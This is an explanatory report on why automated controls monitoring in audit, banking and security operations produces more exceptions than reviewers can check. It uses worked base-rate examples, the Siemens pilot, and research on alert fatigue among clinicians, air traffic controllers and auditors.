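# Exception overload and false positives in automated controls monitoring

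## How automated monitoring turns a rule into an exception

Automated controls monitoring uses software to test an organisation's records against rules and list every record that breaks one. Companies, banks and public bodies run these tests on payments, payroll, expense claims, user accounts and computer system settings. A record that a test flags for review is called an exception (banks and security teams usually say "alert"), and a person then has to find out whether anything is wrong. Often nothing is, and many systems raise more exceptions than the staff can investigate.

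The tests check controls. *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring*, a 2025 guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, defines a control as any action by management, the board or others that manages risk and makes the organisation more likely to reach its goals. Examples include a second signature on large payments, a spending limit on a purchasing card, a minimum password length, and a ban on the same clerk both setting up a supplier and paying it. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which the US Government Accountability Office sets for federal agencies, warns that even a well-designed system gives "reasonable, not absolute, assurance", because people make mistakes or collude, and managers sometimes override the controls.

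Auditors traditionally checked controls by sampling transactions, perhaps months after the event. Software can instead test every transaction and list each card payment that exceeded the cardholder's limit or went to a prohibited merchant. It can also compare what each user account can approve with what its owner's job allows, and list changes to system settings since a recorded baseline. Perols and Murthy (2011), in *Information Fusion in Continuous Assurance*, call tests on transactions data-oriented and tests on computerised controls control-oriented. They consider control-oriented tests often more efficient. For example, an auditor who confirms that the payment system refuses unapproved invoices, and that nobody has switched this control off, has evidence about every invoice at once. The approach works only for controls that software can test.

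Automated monitoring is called continuous monitoring when management tests its own controls and transactions, and continuous auditing when the testing is done by or for auditors, who are meant to be independent of management. Both use largely the same techniques, and the IIA advises auditors to do more of the work where management does little.

Tests described as "continuous" often run at intervals. The IIA's examples include a daily test for duplicate payments, a payroll test each pay period and a monthly test of purchase cards. In a 2006 survey by the accounting firm PwC, which Perols and Murthy cite, 81% of firms had or planned a continuous process. Of those firms, 57% ran it quarterly and only 9% daily.

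### One invoice rule, step by step

A company's policy might require a second approval on every invoice above $50,000. To check that staff follow the policy, the company writes a monitoring rule that flags any invoice above that amount without a second approval.

Monitoring begins with data extraction. Some designs test each transaction inside the accounting system as it goes through. Others use a separate program that periodically copies records out and tests the copies. Suppose the company runs a separate program every night. For each invoice, the program copies the number, supplier, amount, date and names of the approvers.

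Then comes the test, which is one line long:

```
flag the invoice if amount_usd > 50000 and second_approver is empty
```

The rule's threshold is $50,000. An invoice above that amount becomes an exception if its second-approver field is blank, and an invoice for exactly $50,000 passes either way. Nothing else about the invoice affects the result, including the reason for the purchase.

When both conditions hold, the program records an exception with the invoice's details, the rule it broke and the date. The exception shows that two fields contain certain values, but the company does not yet know whether anyone did anything wrong.

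An exception has to reach someone who can judge it. The US Army, for example, uses software called Insights on Demand to monitor its purchase cards, the charge cards staff use to buy supplies. *Data Mining Case Review and Closure*, part of the Army's purchase-card rules, describes the process. The software tests every transaction and opens a case whenever one breaks a rule. It sends the case to the billing official responsible for the account, who checks the cardholder's paperwork and answers a set of questions. A program coordinator then reviews the paperwork too, records a finding with an explanation, and closes the case. The billing official has 15 days from the end of the billing cycle and the coordinator has 30. If cases are still open after 30 days, a more senior coordinator must suspend the account.

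Routing can fail simply because an official has not logged in. U.S. Bank's *Insights on Demand Frequently Asked Questions* (2019), written for military users of the same program, explains why some cases have no owner. An official who has not logged in to the bank's card system for 60 days will often become inactive there, and the program then stops sending that person cases and looks for an alternate. If it finds none, it creates the case without an owner, and someone higher up has to open it and enter a name.

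In the company example, the exception goes to a reviewer in the finance department, who opens the purchase order, looks for an approval the system might have missed, and may phone the buyer. The reviewer then records a disposition, which is the decision that closes the exception and the reason for it. In the Army's scheme, the coordinator also chooses a corrective action, ranging from informal counselling and refresher training to cancelling the card or calling in an investigative agency. How well organisations record these decisions affects whether they can learn from them.

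### Three outcomes under one name

Suppose that three invoices, each for $62,000, come up on the same morning. The exceptions look alike.

On the first invoice, a second manager did approve the payment, but entered the approval an hour after the nightly copy was made. The flag is wrong because the data was out of date. A badly written rule can also cause a false flag, for instance by treating supplier refunds as invoices. Stale data causes problems in practice. Oklahoma's state government loads its purchase-card data into analysis software once a month, and Oklahoma OMES's *Purchase Card Flags and How to Correct* warns cardholders that later corrections in the bank's system do not carry over. Staff have to write to the auditors to get a flag updated. Expel, a security firm, describes a rule that flags a login as coming from outside the United States when the address is in Kentucky.

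The second invoice was for emergency repairs after a pipe burst on a Sunday. Company policy lets the finance director authorise such work alone, and the director did so and kept a note. This flag is correct, since the invoice is above $50,000 and has no second approval, but the director's conduct is acceptable.

On the third, a manager paid a supplier and ignored the policy. That is a real fault, and the exception is a true exception.

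Security firms have built these distinctions into their software. Microsoft requires anyone who closes an incident in Sentinel, its security monitoring product, to pick a classification from a list. "True positive" is for suspicious activity and "benign positive" is for activity that is "suspicious but expected". The list has two kinds of false positive, one for incorrect alert logic and one for incorrect data. WithSecure's *Closed Resolutions for Broad Context Detections* likewise separates a false positive from "accepted behavior", which is intentional and authorised. Both firms also offer an option for cases where the reviewer lacks the evidence to tell which of the three outcomes applies.

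Microsoft's *Advanced Threat Analytics suspicious activity guide* defines a false positive as an alert about activity that never happened, so the burst-pipe invoice would count as a kind of true positive. This report uses the term more broadly, for any exception that reveals no fault, whether because the data or rule was wrong or because the conduct was acceptable. The broader definition suits the question of workload because reviewers spend time on the exception either way. A security team that uses the narrow definition can therefore report a low false-positive rate even if its reviewers spend most of their day on harmless events.

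### Why acceptable conduct is the hardest to remove

A company can fix the cause of a false positive. For example, it can run its nightly copy later or exclude refunds from the rule, and that group of false positives stops. The burst-pipe invoice can't be fixed this way, because the rule worked as intended. The rule uses only two fields, and an honest emergency and a manager's evasion look identical in both. Telling them apart requires knowing whether a pipe burst and whether the director had the authority, and neither fact is in the data.

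Adding an emergency field and exempting any invoice marked in it is an obvious fix, but it would let anyone avoid a second approval by ticking the box. Oklahoma OMES instead lists emergency acquisitions among the purchases it reviews, alongside possible split purchases and transactions over $25,000. Similarly, in an example on Microsoft's support site, an administrator takes on elevated access rights to install a legitimate change. The alert reveals nothing wrong, but in most cases the security team would still want to know about it.

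An exemption can work when acceptable conduct is regular enough for a rule to describe. In the U.S. Bank document, a reviewer asks about handling the same type of case every month for regular purchases. The bank answers that commands can tailor certain rules, such as those on weekend purchases or a particular category of merchant, down to the individual cardholder. The *Data Mining Case Review and Closure* rules allow tailoring only for a second tier of tests, while the first tier is mandatory for every card in the Department of Defense. As a safeguard, the program sends reviewers a random 1% of the cases that tailoring has closed automatically.

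Exemptions also need limits, because the same act can be harmless one day and an attack the next. Microsoft gives the example of maintenance work, which can trigger alerts that would be true incidents at other times. An exemption that an analyst creates from such an incident therefore expires after 24 hours by default. Microsoft also suggests combining conditions so that an exemption covers one user at one network address and the alert still applies to that user elsewhere. Both limits lower the chance of hiding a real fault but leave more harmless exceptions in the queue. A burst pipe cannot be scheduled, so no narrow exemption is available for it.

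This group may also be the largest, at least in security work. Expel tells its customers that most behavioural signatures, the rules that look for suspicious patterns of activity, will end up in its benign category, where the rule fired as intended but the context was harmless. Expel gives no count and is describing only its own rules, and the same may not be true of invoices.

### Precision, recall and base rate

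Three ratios describe how well a rule performs. The table gives invented counts for one month of the invoice rule. "Faulty" means that nobody with the proper authority approved the purchase.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 32 | 168 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 19,792 | 19,800 |
| Total | 40 | 19,960 | 20,000 |

Precision is the share of exceptions that are true exceptions, here 32 of 200, or 16%. Recall is the share of all real faults that the system flags, here 32 of 40, or 80%. The base rate is the share of all monitored records that are faulty, here 40 of 20,000, or 0.2%. The system flagged fewer than 1% of the sound invoices, but false positives still outnumber true exceptions by about five to one, as is usual when faults are rare.

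Suppose 48 of the 168 false positives came from bad data or a badly written rule, and the other 120 from acceptable conduct. If the company repaired every data feed and corrected the rule, 152 exceptions would remain, and precision would rise from 16% to only 21%.

Reviewers see only the top row of the table. The company can calculate its precision from their dispositions, but these do not reveal the eight missed faults. One of those faults might be an $80,000 purchase that a buyer split into two $40,000 invoices, neither of which meets the rule's condition. So a company that has reviewed every exception still cannot know its recall or the base rate.

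### Audit by exception

The case for this approach goes back at least to continuous process auditing, a system AT&T developed between 1986 and 1991. According to a Rutgers presentation, the system's aim was to monitor key corporate processes continuously "in order to achieve audit by exception", meaning that the auditor examines only what the software flags.

This saves labour if the exceptions are few enough to read. At half an hour each, the 200 exceptions in the table, all from a single rule, take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of one person's full-time work. Of those hours, 84 go on sound invoices. Whether the company can handle this load depends on its review capacity, the number of exceptions its staff can investigate properly in a given period. The rule does not take this capacity into account.

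Perols and Murthy observed in 2011 that existing designs concentrated on detecting exceptions and left people to group and interpret them. The IIA now cautions auditors that a new monitoring programme may flag a high volume of transactions, and that auditors unfamiliar with the business systems may misread the results. It expects the workload to fall as controls improve and the tests are refined, but does not estimate by how much.

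## Why rule-based monitoring flags more than reviewers can check

Almost all the records a company monitors are sound, so the number of exceptions depends mainly on the false-flag rate, which is the share of sound records that its rules flag. A company that can estimate this rate, its recall and its base rate can work out its reviewers' workload before it switches the system on.

Suppose a company tests 1,000,000 records and 1 in 1,000 is faulty. Its rules catch 90% of the faulty records and flag 2% of the good ones. That means they flag 900 of the 1,000 faulty records and 19,980 of the 999,000 good ones. Reviewers receive 20,880 exceptions, of which 4.3% are faulty records. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes 5,220 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's full-time work. If the million records cover a single month, the company needs about 30 full-time reviewers.

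The same calculation works for any system:

```
precision = (base rate × recall)
            / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-flag rate)
```

The numerator is the share of all records that are faulty and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share that are good and flagged. In the example, 0.0009 divided by 0.02088 gives 4.3%, the share of flagged records that are faulty.

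Even if the rules caught all 1,000 faults, precision would rise only to 4.8%. Lowering the false-flag rate helps much more. For half the exceptions to be true, the rules must flag only as many good records as faulty ones, which means 900 of the 999,000 good records. That is a false-flag rate of about 0.09%, about 22 times lower than the 2% in the example.

| False-flag rate | Exceptions | Precision | Review hours |
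|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 20,880 | 4.3% | 5,220 |
| 1% | 10,890 | 8.3% | 2,723 |
| 0.5% | 5,895 | 15.3% | 1,474 |
| 0.09% | 1,799 | 50% | 450 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 90% | 250 |

The table keeps recall at 90% throughout, which is optimistic. A rule narrow enough to spare more good records usually misses more faults too.

In this example, better tests would have to produce nearly all of the fall in workload that the IIA expects. If better controls cut the faults from 1,000 to 100, the rules would still raise 20,088 exceptions, less than 4% fewer than before, and precision would drop to 0.4%. Better controls would reduce the workload further only if they also reduced harmless irregularities, for example by getting managers to enter their approvals on time.

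Even at a precision of 4.3%, checking exceptions finds far more faults than checking records at random. An auditor who samples 1,000 of the million records should expect to find one fault, while 1,000 exceptions picked at random should contain about 43. But a company with only 250 hours for review, enough for those 1,000 exceptions, would leave the other 857 detected faults unreviewed. Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding*, reject random selection because the sample contains no higher a proportion of true exceptions than the whole list.

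### Axelsson's base-rate argument

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is judging a warning by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the event is. If rules catch 90% of faults and pass 98% of good records, someone who hears only those two figures may well assume that a flagged record is probably faulty.

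Axelsson imagined a system that logs 1,000,000 records a day and has two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so only 20 records are evidence of an attack. Even if the detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags just 1 good record in 100,000, it raises about 10 false alarms, a third of all its alarms. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a detector more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

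The numbers were illustrative, and a company's invoices are probably faulty far more often than 1 time in 50,000. The argument still applies to invoices because it doesn't depend on what the records contain or how the detector works.

### Are rules to blame?

Svanberg and colleagues attribute overload to the combination of rare errors and rule-based monitoring. They object that rules offer no easy way to set the probability at which a record becomes an exception. An auditor with 20,880 exceptions and time for 1,000 would like the 1,000 most likely to be faults, but a rule only separates records that break it from those that don't. A statistical model can give each record a probability of being a fault, so the auditor can raise the cut-off until the list is short enough. Raising the dollar limit in a rule also shortens the list, but it removes the smaller invoices, which may be at least as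 likely to be faulty as the larger ones.

This explains why a company with rules has trouble shortening its list, but it does not fully explain why the list is long, since the formula above also applies to statistical models. Models that look for unusual records without examples of known errors to learn from cannot tell which unusual records matter, and Svanberg and colleagues themselves report that these models often produce overwhelming numbers of exceptions.

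There are several reasons why so many good records break a rule, and most of these reasons can apply in the same company at once.

**Many rules test the same record.** Rules that each rarely flag a good record can together produce a false-flag rate of 2%. Suppose the company runs 20 rules and each flags 0.1% of good records. Together they raise 19,980 false exceptions, the same number as in the example. If the rules err independently, these exceptions fall on about 19,790 different records. If the rules tend to flag the same records, the exceptions fall on fewer records, and reviewers see the same payment several times, flagged by different rules.

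Perols and Murthy point out that a single exception may relate to the transaction, the control meant to prevent the problem, the employee who recorded the transaction or the manager who approved it. If one manager habitually approves invoices late, a system that lists exceptions by transaction shows hundreds of apparently separate problems.

**Fixed limits don't adjust to context.** A $5,000 limit on card purchases may never flag an office manager's purchases but may flag a laboratory manager's every week. Limits also become outdated as prices rise. If prices rise by 20% and a company keeps its $50,000 invoice limit, purchases that used to cost between about $41,700 and $50,000 now exceed it, although they are no riskier. Best, Singh and Halliday (2023) describe a similar difficulty with compliance targets in *Reducing Barriers to Adoption of CCM Through Alarm Management*. If a company sets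 a 95% target for compliance with a policy and consistently achieves 94%, it is unclear whether the system should keep raising an alarm.

**One error in master data can cause many exceptions.** Master data is the set of standing records that transactions refer to, such as the list of suppliers with their addresses, bank accounts and agreed prices. An error in a record affects every transaction that uses that record. If a clerk enters the wrong agreed price for a supplier who sends 300 invoices a month, a rule that compares invoices with agreed prices raises 300 exceptions a month until someone corrects the entry. The mistake is real, but a reviewer who checks the 300 invoices one by one finds the same mistake each time.

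**Rules go out of date if nobody updates them when the business changes.** *Continuous IT System Auditing* (Walker, 2015) suggests scripts that download the settings of routers, firewalls and other network equipment, compare them with a baseline, and notify the auditor and the network manager of any differences. If the network team makes an approved change to 500 devices and nobody updates the baseline, every run will produce 500 exceptions until someone does. Rules can also produce false exceptions when they predate a new subsidiary, supplier or pay scheme.

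**Access rules test what people could do.** The ban on the same clerk both setting up a supplier and paying it is meant to prevent payments to invented suppliers. The usual test checks permissions. If an administrator gives 80 clerks a job role that includes both permissions, the test raises 80 exceptions, even if no clerk has ever used the two together. Whether these are false positives depends on what the company is looking for. They reveal a real control failure in the design of one role, but no wrongdoing. A test of the payment records could show whether a clerk had created a supplier and then paid it. It would raise fewer exceptions, but it would miss clerks who have both permissions and have not yet used them together.

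**The people who write rules rarely pay for the reviews.** When a fraud gets through, managers ask why no rule caught it. The person who wrote the rules may have to answer for the miss, while another department's budget covers the hours spent on false positives. The natural response to an incident is therefore to add a rule, but each new rule tends to be worth less than the ones before it. Suppose the company in the example adds a twenty-first rule, which finds five of the 100 faults that the others miss and flags another 0.1% of good records. It raises 1,004 exceptions, and reviewers spend about 50 hours on them for each new fault, compared with fewer than six hours per fault for the original rules. The rule's author can still point to five faults that the company would otherwise have missed.

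### The Siemens pilot

The best-known trial of such a system took place in the US internal IT audit department of Siemens, the German industrial group. The researchers first published their account in 2006, and it reappeared in a later collection as Alles, Brennan and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls*.

Siemens ran much of its business on SAP, a software package for accounting, purchasing and other processes. Walker, drawing on later interviews with audit managers, reports that each audit needed a team that could cover every part of SAP and took almost 70 person-days, plus travel, so the audit department could visit each site only once every two years. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law that makes companies and their external auditors vouch for financial controls, required more than this, and the department had to comply without hiring.

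The pilot was control-oriented, meaning that it tested SAP's settings rather than individual payments. A setting might determine, for example, whether SAP accepts two invoices with the same number. The monitoring software ran as a separate system on top of SAP and had read-only access.

The team first had to find out how much of the existing audit programme it could automate. According to Walker, the initial estimate was 25% of the audit actions, which the department raised to 68% after working through the programme. Half of the controls in the pilot needed little or no modification, and the auditors could rework roughly another quarter. Alles and colleagues concluded that people had "grossly underestimated" how far audit procedures and judgment can be turned into formal rules. To save money, the team stayed close to the audit programme Siemens had already approved, but it still had to redesign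 some procedures to separate the parts software could do from those that needed a person.

This division of labour may help to explain the alarms that followed. A human auditor who finds an odd setting can ask the site's staff about it and, if there is a good reason for it, move on without writing anything down. Software cannot ask first, so it raises an alarm that somebody then has to check with the staff.

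Testing more often also multiplies alarms. Walker reports that many of the tests moved from a two-year cycle to a daily one, which means about 730 runs in place of one. A program that does not detect repeats can report the same wrong setting on every run, whereas an auditor who visits every two years would note it once.

The system raised too many alarms for its users. Alles and colleagues call these surges "alarm floods" and list preventing them among the critical tasks in building such a system. According to Best and colleagues, the audit department worried that auditors would ignore alarms or switch them off, especially in the early stages.

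One of the three remedies the team tried was to arrange alarms in a hierarchy, so that not every alarm needed the same attention. Best and colleagues cite an example from a 1991 paper by Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper on AT&T's system. That hierarchy had four levels: minor alarms, low-level operational alarms, alarms that call in an auditor to investigate, and alarms that warn auditors and top management of a serious crisis.

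The team also chose who received each alarm according to that person's role. Best and colleagues give the example of staff training in computer security. A company's board might be alerted only when more than 5% of employees have failed both the basic course and the last five phishing tests, in which the company sends its own staff simulated scam emails. The chief information officer and the head of human resources might follow everyone who missed the course or failed the last two tests. The same records would produce very few alarms for the board and many for the managers who can act on them.

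Finally, the team made it easy to turn entire groups of controls on and off. Of the three measures, this one most directly reduces the number of alarms. A hierarchy ranks alarms by how serious they would be if true, not by how likely they are to be true, and routing divides them among more reviewers. Turning groups off is also the riskiest measure, because it removes true exceptions along with false positives. Perols and Murthy object that the switched-off alarms may have contained valuable information. Switching groups off let auditors concentrate on what they considered the most severe problems, but they had to decide which groups mattered before seeing what those groups would have found.

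Siemens had floods of exceptions even though its system tested control settings rather than transactions. Svanberg and colleagues observe that such control-oriented systems typically generate fewer exceptions than systems that test transactions, which may number in the millions. Testing every payment is therefore likely to burden an audit department even more than testing settings.

Siemens's auditors had justified the project with an estimate of the labour it would save. Walker extrapolates from that estimate to the 68% figure, which gives projected savings of $53 million in the first year and $271 million over five years. Walker's table includes $1 million for the cost of the system but nothing for the time people would spend on its exceptions.

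Siemens later adopted transaction monitoring on a much larger scale, in a separate project with the software firm ACL. Treasury & Risk's *Raising Red Flags* (2008) reports that ACL's software was already running in more than 250 Siemens units, flagging exceptions at each stage from purchase order to payment. US authorities were investigating Siemens at the time, and the software was meant to warn executives of fraud and errors before they became front-page news. A company under investigation has strong reasons to fear missing a fraud, so few of its staff are likely to argue for fewer flags.

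### Ten modules in an accounting package

Roger Debreceny and colleagues had the same problem in 2003 with a much smaller system. According to Perols and Murthy, Debreceny's team added ten audit modules to Microsoft Great Plains, an accounting package, as a proof of concept. The modules used stored procedures and triggers, small programs inside a database that can run automatically when a record changes. The tests therefore ran inside the accounting system, unlike those at Siemens.

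The modules detected anomalies but flagged more than users could process, and Debreceny and colleagues left that problem to future research. Ten tests were enough to cause overload. The two projects differed in size, software and design, so the location of the tests is unlikely to be the main cause.

Perols and Murthy wrote in 2011 that only two studies had reported on actual implementations of continuous assurance, and both had reported too many alarms. The results agree, but they come from very few cases. Having too many alarms also doesn't show what share of them was true, since even accurate alarms can overload a department with few enough people.

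Svanberg and colleagues argue that overload explains why few organisations have adopted continuous auditing after three decades of research. This is plausible, because a company gains little from testing every record if nobody can follow up the results. But they also mention other obstacles, such as difficulty extracting data from large business systems, and we can't tell from low adoption alone which obstacle mattered most.

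### What six Australian practitioners reported

In 2021, Best and colleagues interviewed six experienced assurance professionals in Australia, who worked in a range of roles and industries. The interviewees regarded the risk of alarm floods as a key barrier to adopting automated monitoring. They thought the risk was highest where nobody clearly understood what a test was meant to achieve or why it mattered.

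One interviewee said that a flood of alarms can reflect many real faults, because staff throughout an organisation are not following its policies or managers are running its controls badly. If the organisation does not look for the common cause, the volume leads people to switch the alarms off. The base rate of faults in such a company is high, so the precision of its rules is high too. In the worked example, if 10% of records were faulty instead of 0.1%, the same rules would raise 108,000 exceptions and 83% of them would be true, so treating them as noise would be a serious mistake. Some of the breaches may still have an innocent explanation. Best and colleagues cite earlier research which found that organisations where people do not follow procedures also override many controls temporarily for operational reasons.

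Another interviewee complained that alarms come without context, so the person who receives one may not know which risk it concerns, whom it applies to or what reporting it would achieve. The interviewee wanted auditors and the people they audit to talk to each other, to reduce the chance that many alarms would be ignored. The interviewee also suggested that some organisations may need to lower their expectations of a test that takes great effort to satisfy.

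A third challenged the idea that an unusual event deserves an alarm. On this view, a company should first watch a measurement over time, and might raise an alarm only after more than three months of exceptions. It need not go to the expense of creating alarms for controls in which it already has high confidence. The three-month rule would suit a measurement that deteriorates slowly, such as the share of staff who complete their training, but it would be a poor way to catch a single fraudulent payment, which may never show up in a trend. The advice about trusted controls also needs care, because confidence in a control can be out of date, and monitoring is one way a company finds that out.

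Practitioners in the six interviews were still describing alarm floods 15 years after the Siemens paper, and at least one of them had seen floods in which the alarms were correct. Six interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and the interviewees gave opinions and experiences without counts of alarms.

### Comparisons with banks and security teams

Banks have counted alerts on a much larger scale. The law requires them to watch for money laundering and to send the authorities a suspicious activity report when they have grounds for suspicion. The Bank Policy Institute, an American industry association, surveyed its members for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). Participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 reports, about one for every 25 alerts.

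Read as a false-positive rate, this is 96%, close to the 95.7% in the worked example, but the two figures are only roughly comparable. Several alerts about one customer can lead to a single report, which overstates the false-positive rate, while some reports begin with a tip from a bank employee rather than an alert, which understates it. A report also records an unproven suspicion. In the same survey, a median of about 4% of the reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. If follow-up were the test of a true exception, only about one alert in 600 would count. That test is too strict, since investigators may use a report without telling the bank. The association also had an interest in showing how much of its members' work was unproductive, because it was arguing for changes to the rules they had to follow.

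Security teams face a similar load, and their figures are even harder to interpret. The number in the title of *99% False Positives*, a 2022 study by Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic, reflects how practitioners perceive their alarms, not a measured rate. The researchers surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, which watch an organisation's networks for attacks, and interviewed 21. The practitioners attributed most of their so-called false positives to what the study calls benign triggers, where the alarm correctly detected an event that turned out to be legitimate behaviour. Most of what they called false positives would therefore not count as such under Microsoft's narrow definition.

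## How reviewers respond to frequent false alarms

Reviewers who find that most exceptions are false alarms tend to follow up fewer of them. This decline is known as alert fatigue, a term that covers at least three processes. Reviewers may stop noticing flags that look alike, run out of time to check them, or conclude that they are probably wrong. Each process calls for a different remedy, so a company that misjudges the cause can spend a lot of money on a remedy that has little effect.

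### Three causes of a declining response

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated signal, as when people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. It depends on repetition, so reviewers can habituate to accurate flags as well as false ones. The effect should be strongest for flags that look identical, and the response should recover when the flags change or the reviewer takes a break. A company can counter habituation by merging repeated flags, making serious flags look different and rotating reviewers.

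A shortage of time reduces follow-up even if reviewers take every flag seriously. A reviewer with 60 exceptions and time for 20 has to leave 40 unread or give all 60 a third of the attention they need. When time is the constraint, follow-up should fall in busy weeks and recover as soon as the queue shrinks, however accurate the flags have been. The remedy is more staff or fewer exceptions.

Reviewers can also have good reason to discount flags. If a rule has been wrong 24 times out of 25, its next flag is probably wrong too. Reviewers who reason this way would likely follow up according to each rule's precision, ignoring an imprecise rule even on a quiet day but still responding to a precise one. Telling them to be more vigilant is unlikely to help, because their estimate is correct. The company has to make the rule more accurate or give reviewers information that helps them identify true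 exceptions.

Whether it makes sense to ignore a rule depends on what a missed fault costs. In the earlier example of a million records, 4.3% of the exceptions were real faults, and each exception took 15 minutes to check. If that time costs $15, the company pays about $350 for each fault it finds. Checking is worthwhile if a typical fault costs more than that, even though about 96 checks in 100 find nothing. But reviewers spend time checking and don't bear the loss from a missed fault, so they may have reason to stop sooner than the company would like.

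The three explanations predict different results when a company changes something:

| Change | Habituation | Shortage of time | Reasoned discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire more reviewers | Little effect, unless each sees fewer flags | More follow-up | Little effect |
| Change how flags look | More follow-up, perhaps briefly | No effect | No effect |
| Remove false positives | More follow-up, if repeats fall | More follow-up | More follow-up |

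Removing false positives should help in all three cases, so it is the safest choice when nobody knows the cause. For the same reason, an improvement afterwards doesn't identify the cause.

### Repeated alerts in clinics

Jessica Ancker and colleagues looked for the cause in records of real alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians from January 2010 to June 2013 (*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, 2017). The software warned the clinicians about prescriptions and reminded them of recommended care, and the clinicians could accept or override each alert.

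The researchers found no decline in how often clinicians accepted a new reminder as the months passed, although habituation should have caused one. Acceptance also did not fall as clinicians handled more patients or visits, as it would have if they were generally short of time. It did fall by 30% for each additional reminder in a single visit, and by a further 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. Repeats made up about a quarter of drug alerts and a third of reminders.

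A clinician who has already considered and rejected a reminder for a patient learns nothing from seeing it again, so overriding the repeat looks more like a reasoned choice than habituation. The effect of extra reminders within a visit is harder to classify. Visits are short, and five reminders at once may be too many to consider even on a day with few patients. Patients who trigger many reminders also tend to have more complicated illnesses, and a study of existing records cannot fully separate the two effects.

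Audit systems also produce repeated alerts, such as when a daily test reports the same wrong setting on every run. If auditors behave like these clinicians, merging the repeats would save time and make them more likely to follow up on the remaining alerts.

### Matching responses to reliability

Laboratory studies show that people readily discount unreliable alarms, though often in a wasteful way. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, asked students to respond to alarms while working on another task. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, so if half the alarms were true, they would answer about half. The other 10% answered either all the alarms or none.

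Matching the share of alarms investigated to the share that are true makes little sense if the alarms are indistinguishable. Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 exceptions, of which 43 are true, and investigates 4.3% of them at random. The reviewer should expect to find about two true exceptions in those 43 investigations. Since each exception is equally likely to be true, a $15 check is worth making on either all of them or none. To do better, the reviewer needs information about which exceptions are more likely to be true.

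Alarms can also be so unreliable that people would do better without them. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon synthesized 20 studies in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), which gave them 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect automated aid and people with none. The aid's benefit rose steadily with its reliability, and below about 70% reliability, people did worse with the aid than without it. Reliability mattered more when people were busy, apparently because they relied on the aid to save effort for their other tasks.

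The 70% figure refers to reliability, which in this literature usually means the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, including the times it correctly raises no alarm. It should not be applied to the precision of an audit rule. The rules in the million-record example are 98% reliable because they correctly pass almost all the good records, yet only 4.3% of their exceptions are true. The people in these experiments could also do the task unaided, whereas an auditor without the rules would have to rely on random sampling, which finds far fewer faults. A list with very low precision can therefore be worth having, though it may not feel that way to the people who work through it.

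### Air traffic control and the cry-wolf effect

The strongest reason to worry about false alarms is the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have heard too many ignore a true one or respond too slowly. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for this effect among air traffic controllers, who receive an alert when two aircraft may come too close. The researchers analysed aircraft tracks and controllers' behaviour around 495 real alerts, of which 45% were false. The proportion ranged from 28% to 58% between control centres, so the researchers could check whether controllers responded worse where false alerts were more common.

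Controllers at those centres failed to respond to more alerts, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts included true ones, or that the controllers responded more slowly. In many cases controllers had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were ignoring false alerts and dealing with real conflicts, as a good reviewer should.

This is good evidence against the idea that false alarms always make people miss true ones. It also shows that response rates can be a misleading measure of alert fatigue, since a low rate may mean only that people recognise false alarms. Researchers have to count the true alarms that people miss to measure the harm.

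Controllers have advantages that audit reviewers usually lack. They watch the aircraft on a radar display, so they can often judge a conflict within seconds. More than half of their alerts were true, compared with about one in 23 exceptions in the worked example. A reviewer with two fields from an invoice may need to find a purchase order and phone a buyer before learning anything useful. One of the Australian practitioners Best and colleagues interviewed complained of this lack of context. The controllers' record suggests that giving reviewers more information with each exception could help them catch true exceptions even where many false positives remain.

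### Auditors and false positives

Research on auditors mostly concerns professional scepticism, the questioning attitude that auditing standards require when auditors assess evidence. Researchers distinguish sceptical judgement (recognising that something may be wrong) from sceptical action (such as doing extra testing or asking the client's managers difficult questions). Frequent false positives could weaken either.

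The working paper *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions* (Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues, 2020) reports the most direct test, an experiment with practising auditors. The researchers gave them red flags, or signs of a possible misstatement in the accounts, from a data analysis tool. They varied the tool's false-positive rate and whether auditors received consistent rewards for scepticism. Auditors were less sceptical when the false-positive rate was high. Consistent rewards increased scepticism overall, but the researchers saw no improvement when the false-positive rate was high and further investigation was less likely to find a misstatement.

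This pattern looks more like reasoned discounting of the alerts than habituation, because the auditors responded to how often the tool was wrong. It is harder to explain why rewards failed. A large enough reward should persuade people to investigate even a very unlikely problem, provided they believe they will be rewarded. The rewards may have been too small to justify the effort, or the auditors may have thought the investigations were pointless regardless of what their supervisors thought. In either case, praising reviewers' diligence is unlikely to help much if the firm leaves a poor tool unchanged.

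Li, in *Behavioral challenges to professional skepticism in auditors' data analytics journey* (2022), writes that following up a false positive can delay the audit report, exceed the budget and strain relations with the client. Auditors on tight budgets are therefore less motivated to pursue the next anomaly. Their tendency to discount flags and their shortage of time reinforce each other, since an hour spent on a flag that is probably wrong is harder to spare when few hours are left. Li concludes that reducing false positives is the main solution, and suggests that researchers also look for ways to support auditors whose tools still raise many of them.

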